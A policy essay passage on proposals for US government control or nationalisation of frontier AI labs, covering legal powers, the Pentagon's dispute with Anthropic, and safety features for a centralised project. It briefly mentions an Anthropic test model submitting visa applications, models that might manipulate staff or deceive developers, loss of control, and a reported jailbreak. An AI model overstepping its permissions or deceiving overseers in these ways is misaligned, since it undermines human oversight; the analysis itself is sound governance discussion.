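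The recommendation doesn't say who would own the results, who would run the programme or how anyone would keep the AI under control. It also lacked specific funding plans, as Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* pointed out. Even the goal is unclear. The Commission defines AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but then adds that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a much more distant goal. All 12 commissioners approved the report, but it contained 32 recommendations on subjects from online imports to biotechnology, so their vote shows little about how closely they had examined this one.

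A far more detailed plan came from Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers whose firm, Gladstone AI, advises the US government on AI security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They argue that the United States has no lead until it secures its AI labs, because China can take whatever the labs discover. American agencies are not allowed to spy on domestic companies, so an advance at a US lab could reach the Chinese military before the American one.

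The brothers also explain why guarding a model's weights is not enough. Even if no thief can enter the project's data centre, a rival can still disable it. The project must then either stop and fall behind, or move to a less secure site where the rival can steal the model. They describe attacks costing about $20,000 that could disable a multibillion-dollar facility for six months. That weakness would be cheap to fix, but others would not, such as electromagnetic signals that leak from the servers or components that only Chinese firms make. Teams studying the problem told them that engineers probably cannot upgrade existing data centres to the necessary standard. In TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Edouard Harris warns that dozens of sites could end up as "stranded assets".

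The Department of Energy would probably own the project, since it has experience with supercomputers, secure facilities and nuclear non-proliferation. But most of the energy and security specialists the brothers asked, including some government officials, doubted the government could run it day to day. The brothers therefore propose a partnership in which the labs build the AI and the department supervises security, control of the models and the chain of command.

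Funding would be divided in the same way. Large cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of Congress's annual discretionary spending. Investors would keep paying for more capable AI in return for profits from models that the project judged safe to sell. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

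Staffing is harder. Harris and Harris regard insider threats as a big problem and note that a large fraction of frontier researchers at American labs are Chinese nationals. They want private firms to vet data centre contractors because official clearances take too long. But a project that shut out foreign researchers would lose many of the people it needed. Refugees from hostile countries helped build the first atomic bomb.

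Harris and Harris would also have intelligence agencies disrupt Chinese AI work from the project's first day, and they accept that this could escalate. They concede that nobody could hide the project's enormous power consumption, so China would learn of it, speed up its own work and try to sabotage the American effort, but they reply that China is already spying and racing. Much of their evidence for this comes from anonymous insiders, and the published version has long redactions. Outsiders therefore cannot check the claim that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab, although there are known cases of theft, including one by a former Google engineer. Harris and Harris also want the project to be able to halt if a superintelligence looks too hard to control, and they value better intelligence on China partly because it might allow the United States to choose not to build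 one.

### Public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the labs trained their models on generations of books, art, code and conversation, mostly without permission or payment, so the public should share in the proceeds. Norway and Alaska did something similar with oil revenue.

Under his bill, shareholders would hand half the stock to the public fund, and the companies' managers and staff would stay in their jobs. A firm like Google, which has large businesses outside AI, would have to separate its AI business so that the public could own half of it. The president would have to pick the fund's seven overseers from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress. With half the votes, the overseers could block most proposals, but they would need support from at least one other shareholder to pass one.

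*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, estimates that an annual payout of 5 percent would come to more than $1,000 per person. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States. But young companies that reinvest everything they earn may pay no dividends, and the fund would then have to sell shares each year to make the payments, gradually losing the votes that the plan depends on. Sanders says of AI that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", but the government would have a strong reason not to use its votes that way if it were sending every voter a cheque from AI profits.

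The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, according to Fortune (2026). President Trump's idea of a government stake was much vaguer, and the White House had not said how large the stake would be or how officials would use it.

Sanders assumes that AI companies will stay enormously valuable. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, starts from the possibility that they won't. Schneier and Nathan Sanders note that frontier models cost a great deal to train and lose most of their value within months, when a better one appears. The leading models behave much alike, and Chinese and open competitors give away nearly as good ones for free. The labs could therefore fail as investments while many people still relied on their products. In that case, Schneier and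 Nathan Sanders propose that the US government take over OpenAI and Anthropic.

One proposal would split each AI company in two. Research would go to something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight. The data centres would become utilities, similar to public water or electricity companies, with local or regional owners who would charge regulated fees. Executives and investors would not get large payouts, and researchers would have to accept civil-service pay or leave. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs, though these are much smaller than OpenAI.

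Many researchers would probably leave if private labs were still hiring. Money would also limit a public lab. Schneier and Sanders put the entire federal research portfolio at $200 billion a year, less than the large cloud companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025 alone. A public lab could stay useful on that budget but could hardly stay at the frontier. Schneier and Sanders would accept this, because they dismiss AGI as a fanciful and antisocial goal and would limit training to what the public benefit justifies.

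Spencer Ackerman wants the state to confiscate the labs without waiting for a crash, and without the huge payments to industry that the French government made in its nationalisations of the 1980s. He treats this as a question of sovereignty, meaning whether the public or a few rich men have the final say over a dangerous technology. He argues that the companies cannot set their own limits, and cites a draft bill backed by Anthropic. By his account, the bill would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. He suggests seizing the labs under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Any seizure without payment would conflict with the constitutional rule that the government must give just compensation for property it takes.

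The proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | Owner | Who directs the work | Who pays | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Probably a joint venture of labs, cloud firms and the state | The national-security agencies | Congress and the companies | Theft, command, safety and rivalry with China |
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Not stated; private firms hold the contracts | The executive branch | Congress | China reaching AGI first |
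| Harris and Harris | A partnership, probably under the Energy Department | The labs, with state supervision | Investors for capabilities, the state for security and control | Espionage and sabotage |
| Bernie Sanders | The public and existing shareholders, half each | Company managers, subject to public votes | Existing shareholders, in stock | Concentrated wealth and power |
| Schneier and Sanders | The state, with regional utilities | Public agencies | Taxpayers and users | Market failure and the profit motive |
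| Ackerman | The state | The state | The present owners, who lose everything | Private control of a dangerous technology |

The projects in the top three rows fail if China reaches their goal first. Speed matters much less in the others. Bernie Sanders could count his plan a success if the public blocked a product that would have put millions out of work, even if progress slowed. Schneier and Nathan Sanders would be content with a useful model some way behind the frontier. A government that nationalised the labs for their reasons but then ran them to beat China would have abandoned the purpose of nationalising them.

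### Seven safety features for a national project

Hardly anyone inside the Manhattan Project, a state-run weapons programme, could halt it or even debate its purpose. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) supposes that the US government has already brought AGI development under its direct control, and proposes seven features that could help such a project avoid a catastrophe. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should take control. She draws the features from semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and supports them with precedents from nuclear regulation, intelligence, aviation and manufacturing. She does not report how many experts were interviewed or how many backed each idea, so the list is better read as informed advice than as a consensus.

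The first feature is a set of channels for passing information up to the project's leaders. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, each time training had grown by a set factor, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to urgent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delay in reaching the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Researchers who thought the work was unsafe could take their case to an expert panel, or have someone else present it to keep them anonymous. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, runs a similar process for its own staff.

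The second is a pause protocol, under which any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. They would give the order to one designated person, who would be kept away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever called the halt might then have an hour to justify it in writing, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. A foreign agent could abuse the protocol to delay the project, but Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the approval rule limits that risk. She also describes a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause.

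Training would also stop at planned checkpoints, for example before anyone used a new model inside the project or gave it access to more systems. To continue, the team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. The nuclear regulator expects reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years, but AI developers have no established method for producing such a figure.

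The third feature is a board of civilian experts that would judge the safety cases and need a supermajority to approve going past a checkpoint. An act of Congress would make its decisions binding, whereas the Manhattan Project's panel of four physicists could only advise in 1945. The board would rule on technical safety and leave strategy, such as whether to negotiate with China, to others. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that the line between the two is blurred, since board members who fear falling behind may tolerate more risk.

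Fourth, the project would have internal auditors to look for flaws in its safety methods and a separate team to estimate the probability of catastrophe at every checkpoint. She wants this team to have no part in deciding which risks to take, because someone who has already decided to accept a risk is tempted to understate it.

The fifth feature is a geopolitics division, which would track China's progress and plan for crises such as the theft of a model, a threat of war or an attempted coup by project insiders. It would be separate from the developers, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. The Manhattan Project lacked this separation, and General Groves kept doubting the British evidence that Germany had no bomb.

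The project's sixth component would be a programme to develop verification technology, perhaps at one of the Energy Department's laboratories. It would be outside the project's secret core so that foreign scientists could take part. American and Soviet experts set a precedent in 1988, when they jointly tested ways of monitoring each other's underground nuclear explosions.

The last feature is a plan for automated research, once AI systems can do much of the project's work. The board would approve limits on the systems' authority, and the project would cap how much they could speed up development. If AI made the work 30 times faster, human reviewers might need 30 times as many hours to keep up.

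A project can't follow these rules and also move as fast as possible. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that nobody can yet write a watertight safety case for AI much more capable than today's, so a project that followed her rules would have to pause and wait for the science. The Commission's recommended programme is meant to race. If one project tried to do both, its board would have to choose between pausing and racing at every checkpoint, probably with an intelligence report about China to consider.

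### The Genesis Mission and the "arsenal of democracy"

The US government has already launched a programme that it likens to the Manhattan Project, the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research. President Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025. It is run by the Department of Energy, which Harris and Harris favoured for a superintelligence project. The department is building a shared platform from the supercomputers of its 17 national laboratories, secure cloud services, federal scientific data and robotic laboratories. Researchers are to use it to train specialised scientific models and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. The stated aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

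The order provided no money. In December 2025 the department announced that it would invest more than $320 million in shared computing, scientific models and automated laboratories. That is about a thousandth of what the large cloud companies planned to spend on infrastructure that year.

The Genesis Mission in effect makes the state a large scientific user of AI that also builds some specialised models. The order does not stop private companies from training frontier models, and the government did not take over their staff or chips. The department instead signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which supply the mission with technology while continuing to compete for customers. The mission could give officials useful experience if they ever had to run a larger project, but it gives them no power over what the labs build next.

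A larger version of this approach is the "arsenal of democracy", named after a December 1940 radio address in which President Roosevelt called on the United States to supply the countries fighting Germany. The government mobilised private manufacturers through contracts. It paid for many new factories and leased them to the firms that ran them, and in February 1942 it stopped civilian car production. Boeing's B-29 bomber came out of this system, and *Situational Awareness* notes that the B-29 cost more than the atomic bomb. Boeing later applied what it learned from its bombers to the 707 airliner.

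In an AI version of this approach, the state would decide what it needed, such as secure data centres or models for defending power grids, and pay several competing companies to provide it. The firms would keep their owners, staff and other customers. The Commission's multiyear contracts and DX ratings are closer to this approach than to the Manhattan Project, even though the Commission likens its proposal to the latter.

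Contracts have practical advantages over a merger. Investors keep funding most of the work, researchers keep their salaries, and if one company fails, the government can turn to another. But the companies would still be racing one another, and spies would have several targets. The government could write some of Hastings-Woodhouse's features into its contracts, such as a right for staff to halt training or an outside board with a veto. A lab could reject those terms and keep selling to everyone else, unless the government had the legal power to compel it.

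## What powers does the US government have over AI companies, and how has it used them?

No US law gives the president general authority over AI companies. Officials can use older laws, most of which Congress wrote with factories or foreign trade in mind, and the government's bargaining power as a very large customer. During 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use one of these laws against Anthropic and used another, but otherwise relied mostly on requests and voluntary agreements.

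### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to raise production for the Korean War. Under Title I of the Act, the president can make a company accept orders he considers necessary for national defence and fill them first. The DX rating that the U.S.-China Commission wanted for AI goods comes from this power. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities, which might include data-centre capacity. However, the Act limits his control over civilian markets to scarce goods essential to defence. Anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order risks a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. Title III lets the government lend to companies, or promise to buy their output, so that they expand production. Title VII lets officials demand information from industry.

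President Biden used the Defense Production Act to collect information from AI companies. According to the Cairo Review, his 2023 order on AI required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. Critics thought Congress meant this power for surveys of industrial capacity, not for ongoing supervision of a technology. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on whether they were right.

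If a lab already sells access to a model, it could hardly object to a priority order that moves the Pentagon to the front of the queue. It is much less clear that the government could use such an order to make the lab drop its usage rules or train a different model. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. A lab would argue that its usage policy is a term of sale and that a model without its usual refusals is a product it has never made. The government could reply that the Act is broader than the regulations, which it can rewrite.

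In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former frontier-lab engineer, notes that it is unclear whether the Act can force a company to make a new product, even a ventilator or a mask. It is less clear still whether the Act can compel a training run, because nobody can specify the result exactly in advance, as they can for a ventilator or a mask.

The 1950 version of the Act included a general power to seize property, but that power lapsed in 1953. Congress would therefore have to restore something like it before the president could use the Act to confiscate the labs, as Spencer Ackerman has suggested.

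### Seizure and compensation

The Supreme Court set the main limit on seizure in 1952. Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman did not use the requisition power in the Defense Production Act, which was still in force, because his officials thought its procedures were too slow. The companies sued, and the Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The majority held that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution, and that command of the armed forces did not entitle Truman to seize private mills at home to keep them running.

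Later courts have relied most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. Truman's seizure fell in the weakest category because Congress had considered giving presidents a similar power in 1947 and decided against it.

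A president who seized a frontier lab without a new law would face the same objection. He could claim a graver emergency than a strike, but the lab's lawyers would point out that Congress let the requisition power lapse. An act of Congress would remove most of the legal difficulty. The Cairo Review mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, and describes it as an early sign of contingency planning rather than immediate policy.

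The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, and Congress could not remove that duty. Courts usually measure compensation by what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. In February 2026 Anthropic was worth $380 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026), almost twice the annual federal research budget that Schneier and Nathan Sanders cite. Compensation would cover more than buildings and chips, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can also be property under the Fifth Amendment, and a lab's model weights and training methods are mostly trade secrets.

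Regulating an AI company costs the government far less than nationalising it, because a rule that lowers a company's profits usually does not count as a taking of property and so requires no compensation. A government that mainly wants to decide what a lab may release therefore has a strong financial reason to regulate the lab rather than nationalise it.

### Exports, contracts and shares

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Sharing controlled knowledge with a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. Many researchers at American labs are Chinese nationals, so a strict rule on training methods could stop some of a lab's staff from working. In January 2025 the Biden administration required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump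 administration dropped that rule in May, just before companies had to comply.

Licences also give officials bargaining power. In *State Capitalism in America*, Sandler describes how the Trump administration has used export controls and tariffs to extract payments from individual firms, including Nvidia, and to influence where they invest.

Through procurement, an agency can write conditions into a contract, which a lab is free to turn down. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 also lets an agency exclude a product from its information systems as a security risk, including systems that its contractors run.

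The government has also become a shareholder. In 2025 it converted grants to the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10 percent, but it took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It has more control over U.S. Steel, where a single "golden share" lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters.

Sandler doubts that most of these deals are lawful, because the departments involved have no explicit authority to buy shares in listed companies. The Pentagon invested $400 million in the rare-earth miner MP Materials under the Defense Production Act, and the company warned its investors that a court or a later government might find the deal "unauthorized, void, or voidable". Sandler expects that a shareholder, competitor or taxpayer will eventually sue. This uncertainty might matter little to an AI lab at first, since a company that needs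 permits, electricity and export licences has reasons not to challenge the government in court.

### How long earlier takeovers lasted

The United States has taken control of large companies before, and usually gave them back.

| Companies | Control began | Control ended | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | December 1917 | March 1920 | The government ran the lines and paid the owners rent |
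| AIG (insurance) | September 2008 | December 2012 | The Treasury sold its shares, and the rescue made a profit |
| General Motors | July 2009 | December 2013 | The Treasury sold its shares at a loss of about $11 billion |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (mortgages) | September 2008 | Still under control in late 2025 | Officials had presented the arrangement as temporary |

President Wilson took over the railways under a 1916 law because wartime traffic had jammed them. Congress then guaranteed the owners a yearly payment equal to their average operating income over three earlier years, and required the government to return the lines within 21 months of the peace. When the war ended, the railway unions wanted permanent public ownership and the official in charge wanted five more years of federal control, but Congress refused both. Running the railways cost the Treasury more than $1 billion.

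The companies the US government took over in 2008 and 2009 needed rescuing, so they had little power to resist. The government mostly left managers to run AIG and General Motors, and sold its shares once buyers returned. It kept control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac because the American mortgage market came to depend on its backing, and no administration found a safe way to withdraw it.

Government control ended when the reason for it went away, as when the war ended or share prices recovered, but it continued where the mortgage market still needed support. If a government took over an AI lab because its models were dangerous, the reason for control would probably grow, because the next models would be more dangerous. A frontier lab is also far easier to ruin in four years than a railway, whose tracks still worked in 1920, because a model from 2022 has hardly any value in 2026.

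### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The first open test of these powers came early in 2026. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models for classified work and loosened its terms for national-security customers, but it still prohibited using the models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute based on the later court opinion. In January, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

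Bloomberg Law reported that Hegseth had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic give up its limits, but he did not carry out the threat. On 3 March he formally determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems presented a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The Act and the supply-chain designation rest on opposite claims, because the Act is for products the country's defence needs and the designation is for products too risky to keep.

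Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's supply chain risk designations in two courts and got opposite results. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation, made under the 2018 procurement law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The two-to-one majority accepted that Anthropic's continuing ability to influence its models was a security risk.

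That reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, because every lab that trains and updates its own models has the same ability. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The September ruling still stood in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

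The Pentagon did not get what it first demanded. It excluded Claude from its own systems, but the published terms of the dispute gave it no say over what Anthropic builds or sells to others. Other labs still face a threat, since each now knows what may happen if it refuses the Pentagon's demands.

### From the June order to the cryptography dispute

The administration was gentler at first with civilian releases. In late May the White House withdrew a planned executive order on frontier models, and on 2 June Trump signed a slightly modified version, which set up the voluntary 30-day pathway for early access to models, with confidentiality protections and classified tests. But The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives soon believed officials expected early access and constant consultation before major launches.

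Within weeks, officials directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5. The company had released the model, a public version of its restricted Mythos 5, on 9 June. Anthropic said officials believed they had learned of a way to jailbreak the model (get around its safeguards) but had provided no specifics. Amazon Web Services, a cloud company, had reportedly alerted officials to the problem. Anthropic maintained that the flaw was limited and did not justify a broad restriction.

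The Cairo Review considers the confusion over who had authority to decide more important than the merits of the jailbreak claim. Intelligence agencies, the White House, a cloud provider and the lab seem to have improvised a procedure. Amazon's role is also new. A few cloud companies supply most of the computing power that labs depend on, so a warning from one of them can have much of the effect of regulation, and that company may have a commercial interest in the outcome.

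In early June, Trump raised the idea of public stakes in the labs. The Intel deal was a precedent, but by early December the government had not announced a stake in any frontier lab.

In late September the heads of AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence at the White House. It was voluntary and left the companies largely to police themselves, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". Around the same time he signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

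The Super Intelligence Force followed in October. Jay Clayton leads it with the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. Carter also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it can coordinate agencies and advise the president but cannot order a lab to do anything.

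The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the members commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers and did not discuss new laws or rules. The Pentagon's Emil Michael is to build a system for labs to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The force's leaders had already told companies that they would not tolerate late notification, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications.

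Its members disagree about how far to go. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight, while Michael is wary of anything that might slow development. Scott Kupor, the personnel chief, told Curi that fixed rules could soon be obsolete and that responsibility for AI might be divided among several agencies. He and other officials put more trust in outside audits and direct reports to company boards, because a company that misleads its board or investors can face consequences under securities law.

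The government has also tried to limit AI research through a private request, which became public in December. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the National Security Agency (NSA) since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, which protects online banking and private messages. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared that China would steal the results. VandeHei could not establish whether all the labs complied.

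He also writes that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, the voluntary process of 2 June has become much stricter in practice than the order's text. His account relies on private conversations, though, and the agency disputes at least part of it. Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* on 8 December that the NSA was pushing back on reports of a requested pause.

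Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, the day before VandeHei's article. The companies confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography and had promptly reported them to the government. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to them and would not publish their methods. They did not mention a request to pause, but said that American labs are not the only ones in the field. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, interprets this as pushback against restricting American companies. The argument is the displacement objection applied to one narrow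 field, and the companies making it have an obvious interest in avoiding restrictions.

Congress may become more involved once Democrats, who won both houses in the November elections, take control in January 2027, about six weeks before the task force's deadline. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Bills that have not passed by early January expire with the old Congress, so the sponsors of the MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts would have to reintroduce them. A new law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, but committees could use a subpoena to find out what the NSA's reviews involve without either.

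### Has soft nationalisation happened?

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, set out the thesis of soft nationalisation in 2024, partly in reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of a single government project. They expected the government to gain control of the labs gradually, choosing whichever measures met its security concerns at the time, and to consider full ownership only as a last resort. The frontier AI industry had more than $1 trillion in private funding, and Google and Microsoft had built their business plans around it. Cheng and Katzke thought buying or seizing the industry would be very hard politically and legally, and unnecessary because the government could get the control it wanted without ownership.

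They listed thirteen groups of measures, ranging from closer monitoring to public shareholding. The table combines some of these and sets them against events.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of labs | In use, mostly through voluntary tests; an incident-reporting system is in preparation |
| Government managers inside labs | No known case |
| Joint projects and military use | In use through contracts, though the Pentagon has excluded Anthropic |
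| Limits on what labs develop | A reported request to pause cryptography research, which the NSA disputes |
| Limits on release | Used on Fable 5, and reportedly on several unreleased models |
| Allocation of compute among labs | No known case |
| Control over staff, such as compulsory clearances | No general rule |
| Secrecy of research | Labs consulted officials on what to disclose about cryptography |
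| Public shareholding | A stake in Intel but none in a frontier lab |
| Special taxes on AI profits | Proposed in Congress |

Government control has grown while ownership has stayed private, and it has grown fastest over the release of models with obvious security uses. This general pattern fits the thesis well. Control also came earlier than in Cheng and Katzke's examples, which set low government control in 2027 and medium control in 2029, although they offered these as illustrations, not forecasts.

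Two events fit Cheng and Katzke's account less well. They assumed that the government would avoid slowing American research without an international agreement that included China, except where the work carried large risks and little advantage. That exception doesn't explain the pause the administration reportedly asked for, because breaking codes would be an enormous advantage to the NSA. The Pentagon also pushed Anthropic, a leading lab, out of military systems, when closer integration would have given the state more influence over it.

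Critics of the thesis argue that it treats AI too much like an ordinary industry. They say that if the government became convinced that superintelligence was close and might be uncontrollable, it would find a way past the legal and financial obstacles. The events of 2026 do not settle this, because officials have so far worried about hacking and codebreaking rather than losing control of AI. A government heading for full nationalisation would also probably have started with the steps taken that year. The Cairo Review describes such a progression, from visibility to permission to integration with defence work, with a takeover only if these fail or a crisis strikes.

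### What the state cannot seize

jhallard argues that a frontier AI lab has no recipe comparable to a steel mill's. A government that seized a mill got the furnaces, and most of the knowledge of how to run them was in manuals and a large workforce. At a frontier lab, training runs succeed or disappoint for reasons nobody fully understands, and much depends on a few people's judgement. California does not enforce noncompete agreements, so employees can leave for a competitor. Many of the most important researchers are already rich, so they stay more for the mission and the problems than for the money. The government can't make any of them work without conscription.

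jhallard traces what might happen if the government kept increasing the pressure on an unwilling lab. It first wins access to an existing model, which falls behind competing ones within about three months. It then demands the newest model, finds that the refusals it dislikes are part of the trained weights, and compels the lab to retrain it. The work takes twice as long as normal. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and the lab has to reorganise its teams around the gaps. Investors start to price in political risk, so the lab can no longer raise the money it has promised for computing. The government guarantees the debts and takes board seats in return, and with them come clearances and paperwork. At the end the state controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

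This is a thought experiment, and his profession gives him a high opinion of researchers' importance, but some evidence supports his argument. Meta hired top researchers from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars each, but had not regained a place among the leading labs when he wrote in 2026. The milder government pressure of 2026 has not set off the spiral he describes. The government never forced Anthropic to retrain a model, and the company was still one of the leading labs nine months after the Pentagon blacklisted it.

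The argument is also weaker if the government takes over every lab at once, because researchers who quit would have no other American frontier lab to join. Some would stay because of patriotism or curiosity, as most of the bomb scientists did. Others might go abroad or work on smaller models outside state control. As AI systems do more of the labs' programming and research, more of the labs' know-how is in the weights, which a government can seize. The best researchers therefore probably have less power to limit state control by leaving with each new model.

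## Would one government project be safer than several competing companies?

Even if the US government could merge the leading AI labs and keep their researchers, the merger would remove some dangers and add others. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh these in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, which studies the arrival of advanced AI. They examine how a government decision to leave only one Western AGI project, rather than several, would affect how hard developers race, how easily someone could steal a model, and how much power a few people would hold.

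Their best guess is that a single project is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. They hold this view loosely and describe the note as rough. They feel surest that nobody should be very confident a single project would be good.

### Racing at home and abroad

Racing harms safety because tests and repairs take time. A lab that stops for three months to investigate a worrying result may lose customers and investors to one that carries on. A single project would have no domestic rival, so it could stop without that risk.

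Hadshar and Davidson expect this benefit to be smaller than it looks. Teams inside the project could still compete with one another, and regulation could slow several labs at once without a merger. Competition also gives labs reasons to look for flaws in each other's systems, to publish safety research so that they appear responsible, and to make safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. But while customers will notice if a model writes bad code, they probably won't notice if it would deceive its developers in rare circumstances.

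Some people favour a single project because it means fewer attempts at something dangerous. Suppose each project that reaches AGI has a 5 percent chance of losing control of it, and one such failure is enough for a catastrophe. One project then carries a 5 percent risk, and five together carry a risk of about 23 percent if they fail independently. The true difference would probably be smaller, because labs use similar methods and would tend to make the same mistakes. The calculation also depends on the single project being as careful as the average lab.

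Competition with China is harder to predict. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that going faster early on could let the United States go more slowly later. If it pooled its labs' chips, it might reach human-level AI sooner and with a larger lead. It could then stop for a while between human-level AI and superintelligence, which is when they think AI first threatens human survival and safety work is most valuable. A country only just ahead of its rival could not take that time. Leopold Aschenbrenner's safety argument for a merged project relied on the same idea of building a lead and using it to slow down later.

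The plan fails if the lead does not grow. China might merge its own labs in response, perhaps faster than the United States could. Bureaucracy and the loss of independent teams might cancel out the gain from pooled chips. China could also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Even with a larger lead, the project might not pause. A government that had justified the project by the need to beat China would find it politically hard to stop halfway, and the Manhattan Project continued after Germany had dropped out of the race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would want to use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign of this in the Trump administration, whose announced goal is "global AI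 dominance". The administration's reviews of new models in 2026 do not contradict this, since officials' known worries were hacking and codebreaking.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence at present, at least judging by its public behaviour. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and note that the United States has itself loosened its limits on chip sales to China. If they are right, an American project set up to beat China could prompt it to start racing.

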